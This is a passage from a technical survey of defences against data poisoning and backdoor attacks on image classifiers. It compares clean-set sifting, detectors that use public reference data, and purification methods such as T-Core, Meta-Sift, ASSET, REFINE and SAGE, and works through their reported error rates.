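Confusion Training and ASSET did badly in this setting even with 1,000 clean images. When 20% of the target class was poisoned, Confusion Training found none of the BadNets or Blended poisons, and ASSET found 32% of the BadNets poisons and 23% of the Blended ones. ASSET had done much better in its own transfer-learning tests, but in those it trained an additional full network. When only the top layers can change, poisoned and clean images get much more similar features and losses.

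Zhang and colleagues' own defence, T-Core, therefore starts by looking for a few images that are very likely to be clean. This step, which they call topological invariance sifting, compares where an image lies among the others in several of the network's last layers and uses two rules.

The majority rule removes images that belong to a small group. In each layer, the program clusters the images of each class with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. It keeps only the images that fall into the largest cluster in every layer.

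The consistency rule ranks the images that remain. For each image, the program finds the most similar images in each layer and counts those that appear in every layer and share its label. It keeps the images with the highest counts, up to 1% of the class. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" might lie near ordinary stop signs in an earlier layer and near speed-limit signs in a later one. Few images would be its neighbours in every layer, so it would rank low.

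Zhang and colleagues tested this on five datasets with nine attacks and five poison rates, from 10% to 30% of the target class. In 212 of the 225 combinations, every selected image was clean. Errors were slightly more common on SVHN, a collection of house numbers in which other digits often appear beside the main one. Some of the tests were not very demanding because so few images were selected. In STL-10, a small dataset, 1% of the target class was between five and seven images, and five images drawn at random from a class with 10% poison are all clean 59% of the time. In CIFAR-10, 1% was usually 50 images or more, which would almost never all be clean by chance.

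T-Core then enlarges this small set with Confusion Training, this time using it to find clean images instead of poisons. After training with random wrong labels, the images with the lowest loss now include many clean ones as well as the poisons, but the images with the highest loss are still almost all clean. T-Core adds those to the clean set, trains again and repeats the process. When the set reached 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it contained between zero and seven poisons, depending on the attack. At 25,000 images, it contained up to 387.

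T-Core uses the result to find trustworthy parts of the encoder and to train the final model, gradually adding more data. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR below 10% whether the attacker had poisoned the encoder, the data or both with the same trigger. The process took 18 minutes on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell noticeably on STL-10, in one case from 76% to 65%, because the dataset has only 5,000 images and the method leaves out a tenth of them.

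### Later tests of Meta-Sift

Zhang and colleagues included Meta-Sift in their comparison, again selecting 1% of each class. It selected some poisoned samples under several simple attacks, including BadNets and Blended, although it had selected none under those two in the original tests. It did worst on SVHN when the encoder and the data contained the same trigger. A likely reason for the different results is the difference in training, since Zeng and colleagues had trained whole networks on the suspect data. If the encoder already responds to the trigger, a model built on it can have a low loss on poisoned samples even when the model's own training data is clean.

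Han and colleagues retested Meta-Sift in 2026 to compare it with SAGE, their own method, which relies on a few hand-checked examples. They used three triggerless clean-label attacks, each of which plants 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 to make the model misclassify one particular image. They discarded the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest, which on average included between 24 and 105 of the poisons, depending on the attack and its strength. A random 1,000 would include about ten. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 100,000 images, Meta-Sift found about three of 250 poisons, which is hardly better than chance.

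The poisons left after filtering were often enough for the attack to work. Gradient Matching, one of the three attacks, succeeded in 20% to 60% of trials, compared with 75% to 100% without filtering. Feature Collision, another of the three, succeeded as often as it did without filtering.

Meta-Sift is meant to put clean images at the top of its ranking, but in this re-test Han and colleagues measured how many poisons were at the bottom. They did not report whether the top 1,000 images were clean. Zeng and colleagues had also tested a feature-collision attack with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, and found none in the top 1,000. If both results are right, most of the poisons are in the middle of the ranking, mixed with clean images. Meta-Sift would then be a poor detector but could still supply a good reference set.

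### Is sifting circular?

An auditor wants a clean set to learn how poisoned images differ from clean ones, but every sifting method already assumes such a difference. Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained on clean data has a high loss on poisons, and topological invariance sifting assumes that poisons are a minority whose neighbours change from layer to layer. If an auditor can rely on one of these assumptions, it seems they could use it to detect the poisons directly. Otherwise, the sifted set may contain poison, and the detector that uses it may fail without warning.

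Zhang and colleagues reply that finding some clean examples is much easier than finding every poisoned one. Poisons can take many forms, while clean images of a class are more uniform.

A score that is poor at detecting poisons can still be good at picking out a small clean set. Suppose a dataset has 49,500 clean images and 500 poisons, and a program scores each image for how clean it looks. Both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the poisons' average is two standard deviations lower. To catch 95% of the poisons, the auditor would also have to flag 36% of the clean images, or about 17,900. If the auditor instead keeps the 1,000 images with the highest scores, the chance that any of them is poisoned is a little over 1%.

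So the argument is not strictly circular, because sifting can work with a much weaker difference than detection needs. But clean images must still score higher than poisons on average. If the poisons score higher, the top-ranked images will tend to contain more poisons than a random sample would. This happened when the method that kept the most typical images selected 100 Narcissus poisons out of 100.

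#### Attackers who know the method

An attacker could try to reverse the scores. Zeng and colleagues added noise to poisoned images so that a model trained on clean data would predict the attacker's labels. The model's average loss on these images fell from 5.1 to 0.0015, but Meta-Sift still selected 1,000 clean images. The noise reduced the Narcissus attack's success rate to 6%, but BadNets still succeeded 89% of the time.

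This result is strong but slightly puzzling, because such poisons no longer produce the high loss that Meta-Sift is meant to detect. Zeng and colleagues suggest that selecting few images helps, since a poisoned image must outscore most of the clean ones to be chosen. They leave open whether a better attack could produce poisoned images that score that high.

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that got poisoned images past their own method. They optimised a noise trigger to make poisoned images resemble the selected clean ones in several layers of the encoder at once. When the noise could change each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255, the method selected no poisoned images. At 12 steps it selected four, and the final model had an attack success rate of 21%. At 16 steps it selected 38, and the success rate was 93%. The attacker in this test knew the encoder and the training data, which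 an ordinary contributor would not.

#### Opposite assumptions

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that poisoned images are easier to find than clean ones, so an auditor should look for the poisons first. Their reason is that models learn a backdoor faster than they learn the real classes. Their method, HARVEY, also needs no clean set. It trains an ordinary model on the suspect data and takes the half of the images that the model fits best. It then trains a new model on that half and makes it forget the rest. After about ten rounds of further selection, the model has learned the backdoor very well and little else. HARVEY treats an image as poisoned if this model gives the image's label a probability above one half.

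The final model also fits most of the clean images in the target class. HARVEY recovers these using the model from the first round, which still recognises some genuine features of the class. Models trained on the remaining data had an ASR below 2% across six attacks. Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the whole dataset, a high rate that gives the first model many poisons to learn from.

The claims about loss in HARVEY and Meta-Sift can both be true, because a model trained on the poisons may fit them quickly, while a model that has never seen them gets them wrong. But neither pattern is certain to appear. In Zhang and colleagues' transfer-learning tests, the model learned BadNets poisons about as fast as clean images, and Blended poisons more slowly.

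A year later, in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) moved closer to Meta-Sift's aim by no longer trying to recover all the clean data. Their new method keeps the images that the model is least sure about. After each pass through the data, it measures the entropy of the model's prediction for every image, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. It rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and averages them over the passes. Poisons should have low averages because the model soon becomes confident about them. Averaging is important because selections based on a single pass often contained many poisons.

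The entropy method's selection is meant to be large enough to train the final model, unlike Meta-Sift's. It keeps difficult images, whereas T-Core starts with the most typical members of each class. Poisons that a model learns slowly could therefore get past the entropy method, and poisons that look typical could get past T-Core.

An auditor who doesn't know the attack can't tell from the suspect data alone which of these assumptions holds. To check whether a sifted set is clean, the auditor would need examples already known to be clean or other evidence from outside the dataset, such as the output of CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images.

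## Replacing the clean set with public data: how the domain gap causes errors

Public image collections are an obvious source of clean examples. Many are old and widely used, and they are unlikely to contain the trigger that an attacker put into someone else's data. An auditor checking a set of American traffic sign images could use part of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has about 50,000 photographs of German signs, as the clean reference set.

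The German photographs differ from the American ones in many ways unrelated to poisoning, including sign shapes, lettering, cameras and cropping. A detector that compares suspect data with a reference responds to all of these differences, because the comparison doesn't show which ones an attacker caused. The differences unrelated to poisoning may also be larger, since a different camera changes every photograph, while a yellow sticker covers a small part of perhaps one in a hundred.

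### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a detector gives every image a suspicion score. The scores of clean training images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of poisoned images follow a curve of the same width with mean 4. The auditor sets the threshold at the score that 1% of the reference images exceed. With an in-distribution reference, the threshold is 2.33, and the detector flags about 95% of poisoned images (the TPR) and 1% of clean ones (the FPR).

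Now the auditor switches to a public reference. The suspect images' scores stay the same, and only the threshold changes. The table gives the results for 50,000 training images, 500 of them poisoned.

| Scores of the reference images | Threshold | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the clean training images | 2.33 | 476 | 495 | 49% |
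| 3 points lower on average | −0.67 | 500 | 37,100 | 1% |
| 3 points higher on average | 5.33 | 46 | 0 | 100% |
| Same average, three times the spread | 6.98 | 0 or 1 | 0 | – |
| Same average, half the spread | 1.16 | 499 | 6,100 | 8% |

If the clean training images score 3 points above the public ones, the detector wrongly flags 75% of the clean images. If they score 3 points below, the share of poisoned images it catches falls to 9%. A reference set with the right average score can still fail if it is too varied, as a large mixed collection might be, because its most unusual images push the threshold above the scores of nearly all the poisoned images.

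Missed poisons are more dangerous than false alarms. An auditor whose detector flags three quarters of the data will realise that something is wrong. But in the third row, the detector flags 46 samples, all of them poisoned, so an auditor who inspects them will think it works well. The other 454 poisons stay in the training set, far more than the 25 that the Narcissus attack needed.

The auditor can correct a misplaced threshold by setting it from where most of the suspect data's scores lie, since most of that data is clean. ASSET already sets its threshold in a similar way. Resetting the threshold does not help if the detector also used the reference to learn how to score images, because the scores themselves are then wrong and the poisons may no longer rank above the clean images.

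### When the classes differ

Confusion Training trains the model on wrong labels for the reference images so that it can no longer classify images by their ordinary content. American warning signs are yellow diamonds, while German ones are triangles with a red border. If the wrong labels are all on German signs, they may have little effect on how the model classifies yellow diamonds. The model would then still classify the clean American warning signs correctly, and the method would mistake them for poisoned images.

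Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR, approximates each suspect image's features with a mixture of features from clean images in the same class. It can't do this for a class that the public data lacks. A class with the same name but a different appearance may be worse. German speed-limit signs are round with a red ring, for example, while American ones are white rectangles. If the public signs were German and the suspect ones American, the mixture would leave much of each American sign unexplained. The unexplained part would be roughly the same across the class, so SCR would count it as evidence of a trigger.

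Data gathered from the web is also hard to match with a reference set, because it comes from many sources and a set that matches one of them still differs from the rest.

### Exchangeability and the false-alarm guarantee

Exchangeability makes a reference set suitable for setting a threshold. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if shuffling it does not change the probability of any outcome. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since each card dealt changes what is left.

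Suppose the auditor has 99 clean reference images and one clean image from the suspect set, and the hundred are exchangeable. Leaving ties aside, each of them is equally likely to have the highest suspicion score. If the auditor flags the suspect image only when it outscores all 99 others, the FPR is 1%, whatever shape the distribution of scores has. Conformal prediction generalises this idea. It gives a new image the value

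p = (number of the n + 1 images, including the new one, that score at least as high as it does) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of reference images. Under exchangeability, the probability that p is ε or less is at most ε, so an auditor who flags images with p ≤ ε has an FPR of at most ε. The size of the reference limits how small ε can be. With 30 images, p is never below 1/31, or about 3%.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on this guarantee. The detector uses two datasets, one known to be clean and one that may be poisoned. For each image, it computes a p-value for every possible label against each dataset, and flags the image if no label has a p-value above ε in both. For a stop sign with a yellow square, only "stop" would have a high p-value against the clean data and only "speed limit" against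 the poisoned data, so the detector would flag it. If the two datasets are independent and both are exchangeable with the image, the probability of a flag is at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 2% when ε is 1%.

In tests with a patch trigger and a poison rate of 1%, the detector missed 1.2% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on GTSRB, with false positive rates of 1.6% and 0%. These are good results, but Esfandiari and colleagues compared each clean training set with a poisoned copy of itself, so the reference matched perfectly. They assume the user is protecting a dataset that was once clean, and they did not test a reference from another source.

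With a foreign reference, the guarantee no longer applies. If the 99 reference images score 3 points lower on average, as in the second row of the table above, the chance that a clean suspect image outscores all of them rises from 1 in 100 to about two in three. Esfandiari and colleagues mention that researchers also use conformal methods to detect ordinary changes in a data source. An alarm alone therefore does not show whether the cause is poison or a difference in data source.

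### ASSET with clean sets from other datasets

ASSET's two training goals, a low loss on the clean set and a high loss on the suspect set, almost cancel on clean images only if the clean set is in-distribution. Suppose instead that the average loss on the clean set is C′, which can differ from C, the average loss on the clean part of the suspect set. With P for the average loss on the poisons and π for the poison rate, training minimises

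C′ − (1 − π)C − πP = (C′ − C) + π(C − P).

With an in-distribution clean set, only the second term remains. With an out-of-distribution one, the model can lower C′ and raise C at the same time by learning to tell the two datasets apart, which lowers the objective much more than finding poisons does. At a poison rate of 5%, raising the loss by one unit on all the clean suspect images lowers the objective 19 times as much as doing the same on all the poisons. At a poison rate of 1%, the ratio is 99.

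Pan and colleagues tested this by poisoning 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets patch and running ASSET with clean sets from four datasets.

| Source of the clean set | TPR | FPR | Poisons missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 0.55% | 13 | 260 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.6% | 0.81% | 35 | 380 |
| STL-10 | 87.3% | 3.21% | 320 | 1,520 |
| GTSRB | 0% | 100% | 2,500 | 47,500 |

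The middle two rows show a surprising result: CIFAR-100 was a better substitute than STL-10. CIFAR-100 has none of CIFAR-10's classes, but it comes from the same pool of tiny web images. STL-10 shares nine of the ten classes, but its pictures come from ImageNet and have a higher resolution. So in this test, a difference in how the images were collected did more harm than a completely different set of classes. ASSET does not use the clean images' labels, which may be why it tolerates different classes. This might not hold for a detector that compares images class by class.

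Pan and colleagues consider the results with CIFAR-100 and STL-10 acceptable, but both fail a standard they use elsewhere in the same paper. They count a defence as failed if it leaves more than 30 poisoned images in the data, because they found that this many can still produce an ASR above 30%. Using CIFAR-100 leaves slightly more than 30, and using STL-10 leaves far more. Pan and colleagues did not retrain a model on the filtered data in this test, so the ASR is unknown.

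The last row shows a complete failure, but its exact figures are odd. ASSET sets its threshold using a curve fitted to the half of the images with the lowest losses. At a poison rate of 5%, at least nine tenths of that half must be clean, and most of those images should lie close to the curve, so it is hard to see how the method could flag all of them.

A clean set from the right source can harm detection just as much if it contains poisoned images. When Pan and colleagues put one poisoned image among the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in the clean set, the TPR fell to 85.4%, slightly below the result with STL-10. With ten poisoned images, it fell to 0.16%. An auditor could therefore do better with a closely related public dataset than with a sifted set that might contain a few poisoned images. However, these results come from only one attack, with a conspicuous trigger and a fairly high poison rate.

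### Public data for purifying a model

Most methods for removing a backdoor from a trained model also need a small clean set. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well these methods work when the set comes from another source. They compared several kinds of substitute under the same conditions, though they measured purification rather than the TPR or FPR of a detector.

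The experiments used models trained on 95% of CIFAR-10, GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet, with a poison rate of 10%. The remaining 5%, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, served as an in-distribution clean set. Three other sets were the same size. One contained clean images from the poisoned training data, chosen with perfect knowledge of which were clean. Another contained images with brightness changes that were absent from training, and the third contained synthetic images from generative models. CIFAR-10 also had an external set of ImageNet photographs, shrunk to CIFAR-10's image size and sorted into its classes.

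Six of their seven attacks were dirty-label (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Low Frequency, Input-aware and SSBA). The seventh, SIG, was clean-label and uses a faint wave pattern. They tested seven defences. The simplest is fine-tuning (FT), which continues training the poisoned model on the clean set. FT-SAM, FST and NAD are more elaborate versions of it, and SAU fine-tunes the model on artificial triggers so that it stops responding to them. The other two change less of the model. ANP removes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, and NPD adds a small layer that filters out traces of the backdoor.

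The table shows the accuracy of six of these defences on clean CIFAR-10 images after a BadNets attack. The last column uses a correction that Wei and colleagues propose.

| Defence | Reserved | Changed brightness | Synthetic | External | External, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03% | 86.91% | 88.44% | 82.74% | 86.48% |
| NPD | 87.85% | 87.58% | 87.30% | 84.33% | 86.06% |
| FT | 88.72% | 88.23% | 86.19% | 76.42% | 85.06% |
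| FT-SAM | 90.20% | 89.72% | 87.82% | 79.66% | 86.99% |
| FST | 86.53% | 86.31% | 85.04% | 77.55% | 84.35% |
| SAU | 86.79% | 87.58% | 88.50% | 79.87% | 83.98% |

The backdoor was gone in every case, with an ASR of at most 3.23%, but fine-tuning on the ImageNet photographs left the model 12 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuning on reserved images. Brightness changes and synthetic images reduced accuracy much less, and SAU did slightly better with them than with the reserved set.

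Wei and colleagues think that unfamiliar images push the model's parameters further from their values after poisoned training, so the model loses the backdoor along with some of what it legitimately learned. This can be useful, as with the Blended attack, where fine-tuning removed the backdoor better with unfamiliar images than with clean ones from the training set. They also find that defences which change few parameters are less sensitive to the source of the data. NPD fits this pattern well, losing only 3.5 points with the external set. ANP fits it less well, since it lost 6.3 points, about as much as SAU.

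Using synthetic images in place of clean data can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy after FT-SAM with synthetic images was between 15% and 22%, depending on the attack.

The low ASRs do not show that foreign data is safe for detection. A purification method can succeed by making the model forget a great deal, while a detector has to distinguish the backdoor from everything else. Wei and colleagues provide more relevant evidence in plots comparing the internal features that a poisoned model computes for the different sets, since many detectors compare such features. The brightness changes shifted the features moderately, and the synthetic and external images shifted them most.

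#### Guided Input Calibration

The correction in the last column of the table, Guided Input Calibration, alters the public images to make them more like the training data. It needs no clean training images for this, because it uses the poisoned model as a guide. The model has learned to classify clean training images well, so the method changes each public image until the model gives it the correct label with high confidence. Formally, it looks for a transformation g that

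minimises Σ ℓ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), with ‖g(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖ ≤ δ for every image.

Here xᵢ is a public image, yᵢ its label, f the poisoned model and ℓ the classification loss. The limit δ keeps each image close to its original. In the experiments, g adds a separate pattern of small changes to each image. Each pattern is found in 100 steps and changes no pixel by more than 0.1.

The method recovered between half and three quarters of the accuracy lost by using the external set. With fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 76.42% to 85.06%. FT-SAM with the external set also gained 8 points against Blended and 5 against Input-aware. On Tiny ImageNet with synthetic images, its accuracy rose from a very low level to between 40% and 45%.

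Using a backdoored model as the guide is risky because the quickest way to make it confident that an image belongs to the target class might be to add something like the trigger. Wei and colleagues therefore limit the size of the changes, and they report that the altered images do not resemble poisoned ones. The ASR did rise in some tests, but by less than one percentage point in the BadNets comparison. They say it rose because the altered images are closer to the training data, so the model forgets less.

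They also offer a proof for a simplified model with two classes. Take an altered public image and a training image to which the model gives the same confidence p. The squared distance between their features is at most

4M² − (4/‖W‖²) (log((1 − p)/p))²,

where M is the greatest length a feature vector can have and W is the weights of the model's last layer. At p = 1/2 this comes to 4M², which is true of any two feature vectors and so tells us nothing. As the confidence rises, the bound becomes tighter. But the training image in the proof can be any image with the right confidence, including a poisoned one, since the model is confident about those too. The proof therefore supports the claim that the public images move towards the training data, without ensuring that they move towards its clean part.

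The formula requires every public image to have a label from the model's own list of classes, so the method can adjust for a different camera but cannot supply a missing class. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on reasonably similar public data.

### REFINE and a dataset with the same classes

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for public data in *REFINE*. Their method leaves the poisoned model unchanged and trains a second network to redraw each image before it reaches the model. It also reassigns the model's outputs, so "cat" might now stand for "ship". The second network then has to turn every ship into something the model classifies as a cat, and a change that drastic tends to destroy any trigger.

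In their main tests, Chen and colleagues trained the second network on in-distribution images. In a further test they used CINIC-10, a public dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The poisoned CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 91.18% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. REFINE trained on CINIC-10 reduced these to 88.39% and 1.40%. In another test, which seems to use the same poisoned model, training on in-distribution images gave 90.50% accuracy and a 1.05% ASR, so the domain gap lowered accuracy by about two points.

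This is a far smaller loss than the 12 points that Wei and colleagues found with fine-tuning, even though their external set also consisted of ImageNet pictures in CIFAR-10's classes. Chen and colleagues credit REFINE's labeling method. REFINE uses the poisoned model to label the public images and trains the second network to reproduce those outputs, so the model doesn't have to relearn its classes from unfamiliar pictures.

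The amount of data probably matters too. Wei and colleagues allowed only 2,500 images, while CINIC-10 has 270,000. When Chen and colleagues gave REFINE a fifth of CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 8 points, compared with 3 points for CINIC-10. REFINE may therefore work better with a large public dataset than with a small in-distribution one.

CINIC-10 includes all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images alongside 210,000 from ImageNet, and Chen and colleagues do not mention removing the CIFAR-10 images. If they used the whole dataset, more than a fifth of their public data was in-distribution. The test covered only one attack, and REFINE does not look for poisoned samples, so the result shows that some defences can tolerate a domain gap but not that detectors can.

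### A detector that should transfer between datasets

Public data should work best when the detector looks for a property that all datasets share. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), Zeng, Park and colleagues thought they had found such a property in the frequency spectrum of images. The Meta-Sift experiments later included their frequency detector.

The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that describe gradual changes in colour to fine ones that describe sharp edges. Natural photographs consist mostly of broad waves, but many triggers add fine ones. A small patch has sharp edges, and mixing two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than usual.

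The detector learns to recognise these traces without any examples of real attacks. The researchers damage copies of clean images with random white or coloured blocks, noise, shadows or a faint overlay of another image, then train a network to tell the spectra of the clean images from those of the damaged copies. When the clean images came from the same dataset as the test images, the detector identified 98.5% of triggered images on average.

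An attacker can avoid leaving such traces. Zeng and colleagues designed a smooth trigger by removing the fine waves from the pattern at every step of its optimisation. At a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, it had an ASR of 97%. Training the detector on simpler smoothed patterns was not enough to catch this trigger. They had to train the detector further on images containing the trigger itself, and it then classified 82% of clean and triggered images correctly. The smooth trigger has since become a standard test case, and Wei and colleagues include it in their experiments as the Low Frequency attack.

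For triggers that do leave traces, Zeng and colleagues report that the detector transfers well between datasets. Their detection rates support this, but their accuracy figures do not. Half of the test images were clean, so the FPR follows from the other two numbers:

FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × accuracy.

The table shows this for the BadNets trigger. TSRD is a collection of Chinese traffic signs. The last two columns show results after further training on 100 clean images from the dataset under test and damaged copies of them.

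| Clean images from | Tested on | TPR | FPR | TPR after tuning | FPR after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.6% | 12% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.6% | 63% | 96.0% | 17% |
| GTSRB | TSRD | 86.8% | 71% | 87.1% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 98.0% | 76% | 89.8% | 25% |
| Both | TSRD | 89.9% | 61% | 89.8% | 29% |

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 found more of the triggered German signs than the one trained on German signs, but only because it also flagged most of the clean ones. This is the error in the second row of the worked example. In a training set of 50,000 signs with 500 poisons, it would flag about 31,000 clean images, and fewer than 2% of the images it flagged would be poisoned. Training on images of a similar subject did not help much. The detector trained on German traffic signs flagged 71% of the clean Chinese ones, hardly better than the detector trained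 on animals and vehicles. The fine detail in a photograph depends on the camera, the resizing and the compression, and these can differ as much between two sets of traffic signs as between signs and animals.

Tuning on the 100 local images cut the FPR on German signs from 63% to 17%, but it also lowered the TPR for the Blended trigger on those signs from 96% to 46%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this drop to the large difference between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On the Chinese signs, the same tuning raised the TPR for the Blended trigger.

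Tuning also brings back the need for a trusted sample. Zeng and colleagues argue that 100 clean local images are easy to get, because whoever runs the finished model has access to the images it receives. An auditor who has only the suspect training set would have to take the 100 images from that set, and a single poisoned image among them could disable the detector, as it did in the Meta-Sift experiments.

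## A feature extractor from public data plus a few checked examples: SAGE and AutoDetect

An auditor can also use public data only to train a feature extractor, and take the reference images from the suspect dataset itself. If that dataset comes from an unfamiliar camera, the extracted features may be inaccurate, but they are inaccurate in much the same way for the reference images and the images being checked, so much of the error cancels when the two are compared. This doesn't happen with reference images from another source, because the camera affects only one side of the comparison.

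Another benefit of public features is that the attacker's data didn't shape them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters using FLIP, an attack that changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels but none of its images. Their detector scores an image by the share of its nearest neighbours in feature space that have a different label. In a test that linked dogs to cats, they compared features from different models. With a model trained on the altered labels, a poisoned image outscored a clean one 54.6% of the time (the AUC, or AUROC), hardly better than guessing. With DINOv2, a public model trained on images without labels, the AUC was 96.7%. The first model reached 99.5% when trained on the correct labels instead, so the poisoned labels had caused its poor result by spoiling its features.

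The same switch to DINOv2 also hurt activation clustering, a detector that looks for two groups within a class and ignores the labels of neighbours. Its AUROC inside the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122. The poisoned model's features had put the poisons in a separate group because that model had learned the attack, which DINOv2 had not. Public features can show that an image doesn't fit its label, but they may not reveal the attack in any other way.

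### How SAGE scores an image

In a clean-label attack every label fits its image, so a mismatch with the neighbours is a much weaker clue. SAGE, by Han and colleagues, instead compares each suspect image with a few images from the same dataset that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. The default set for CIFAR-10 has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, 22 in total.

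The extractor is a ResNet-18 with two extra layers that reduce each image to 256 numbers. Han and colleagues train it from scratch on CIFAR-100. They avoid ready-made networks because ordinary training makes classes easy for a final layer to separate, while SAGE needs similar images to lie close together. Each training step therefore resembles the task the extractor is later used for. The step draws 800 images, treats the labels of 200 as known, predicts the labels of the other 600 images from their similarity to those 200, and adjusts the network to improve the predictions.

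To find poisons, SAGE keeps the network fixed and replaces the class labels with the expert's verdicts. The score of suspect image i is

ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ sᵢⱼ), with both sums over the verified images j.

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two images' feature vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The verdict gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The number τ, also learned in training, controls how much more the most similar images count toward the score. SAGE discards the image if its score is at least 0.5.

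Here is an invented vote on one poisoned image, with τ = 13.

| Verified images | Similarity to the suspect image | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 poisons | 0.8 | 32,860 | 65,719 |
| 2 clean, same class | 0.6 | 2,441 | 4,881 |
| 18 clean, other classes | 0.1 | 3.7 | 66 |

The poisons account for 65,719 of the 70,666 units of weight, so the image scores 0.93 and SAGE discards it. A clean image of the same class, with a similarity of 0.7 to the two clean examples and 0.6 to the poisons, would score 0.21, and SAGE would keep it.

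The value of τ matters a lot because the clean examples outnumber the poisons ten to one. Han and colleagues report it as about 13 in one place and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same extractor. At 3.5, the poisoned image in the table would score 0.44, so SAGE would keep it.

The formula has no parameters to fit to the 22 verified images. A classifier trained on them could fit them perfectly without learning to recognise poisons, because with 256 numbers per image, a flat boundary can split almost any 22 images into any two groups.

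### What known poisons add

A detector with only clean examples has to flag anything that differs from them, including clean photographs that are unusual. If it also has known poisons, it can learn which differences indicate poisoning. This works if the remaining poisons resemble the known ones, which is likely for some attacks. Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope, two of the attacks in the tests, move all of their poisons towards one target image in a network's feature space, and another network's features may also reflect part of that shared change.

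*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that training a detector with labelled anomalies helps it find similar ones. But when the labelled anomalies look much like normal data, as clean-label poisons do, the training can make the detector considerably worse at finding different ones. SAGE doesn't train on its known examples, but it could have the same trouble if two attackers poisoned a dataset in different ways, or if one attacker deliberately made the poisons diverse. Han and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it.

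### Attacks without a trigger

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 and one of them on Tiny ImageNet. The three triggerless attacks are Feature Collision, Bullseye Polytope and Gradient Matching, the same three as in the re-test of Meta-Sift. The researchers ran each at three strengths, with 20 trials per setting.

In each of the nine settings, SAGE found an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisons and discarded 1.5% to 2% of the dataset. Of the discarded images, 35% to 51% were clean, which is low given that only 1% of the images in the dataset were poisoned. After this filtering, no attack succeeded in more than one of its 20 trials.

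The table shows Gradient Matching at the middle strength. Deep k-NN and EPIC use no verified examples. Deep k-NN discards images whose label differs from the most common label among their neighbours, and EPIC discards images whose effect on training is unlike that of any other image.

| Defence | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% |
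| Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% |

EPIC matched SAGE's ASR although it removed fewer poisons than the roughly 200 that a random cut of the same size would have removed. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, also planted 500 Gradient Matching poisons in CIFAR-10. Removing one particular fifth of them, along with some clean images, stopped the attack completely, while removing the other four fifths left it fully effective. This may explain EPIC's result. If only a few poisons make the attack succeed, a low ASR is weak evidence that a filter found most of them. The number of poisons SAGE removed is better evidence for it.

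The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. With Gradient Matching, SAGE's final models were about five percentage points less accurate than undefended ones. Deep k-NN's models showed a similar drop, even though it removed only about 200 images, which should hardly affect accuracy. A difference in training between the defended and undefended models may be responsible.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons and discarded 61 clean images. The attack succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six, but a difference this small could be due to chance. CIFAR-10 was an easier case for the extractor because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source. The domain gap may partly explain why SAGE found over 96% of poisons on CIFAR-10 but only about half on Tiny ImageNet, although the number of classes also changed.

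#### Clean examples from every class

The choice of clean images for the expert to verify mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly discarded 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean examples included equal numbers from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random. With random examples, it also needed about five known poisons instead of two to find most of the others.

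The voting formula suggests why. Clean-label poisons are pictures of the target class, so clean pictures of that class resemble the poisons more than pictures of other classes. Twenty random images from ten equal classes will include none from the target class about 12% of the time. When that happens, the known poisons are the closest match for the whole class, and SAGE may discard most of it.

The figure of 180 to 220 doesn't agree with the main results, in which SAGE discarded about 350 to 510 clean images under the same three attacks. Both numbers are small for a dataset of 50,000. SAGE's need for clean images from every class is a bigger practical problem, since two per class would mean verifying 2,000 images for the full ImageNet.

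### Backdoor attacks

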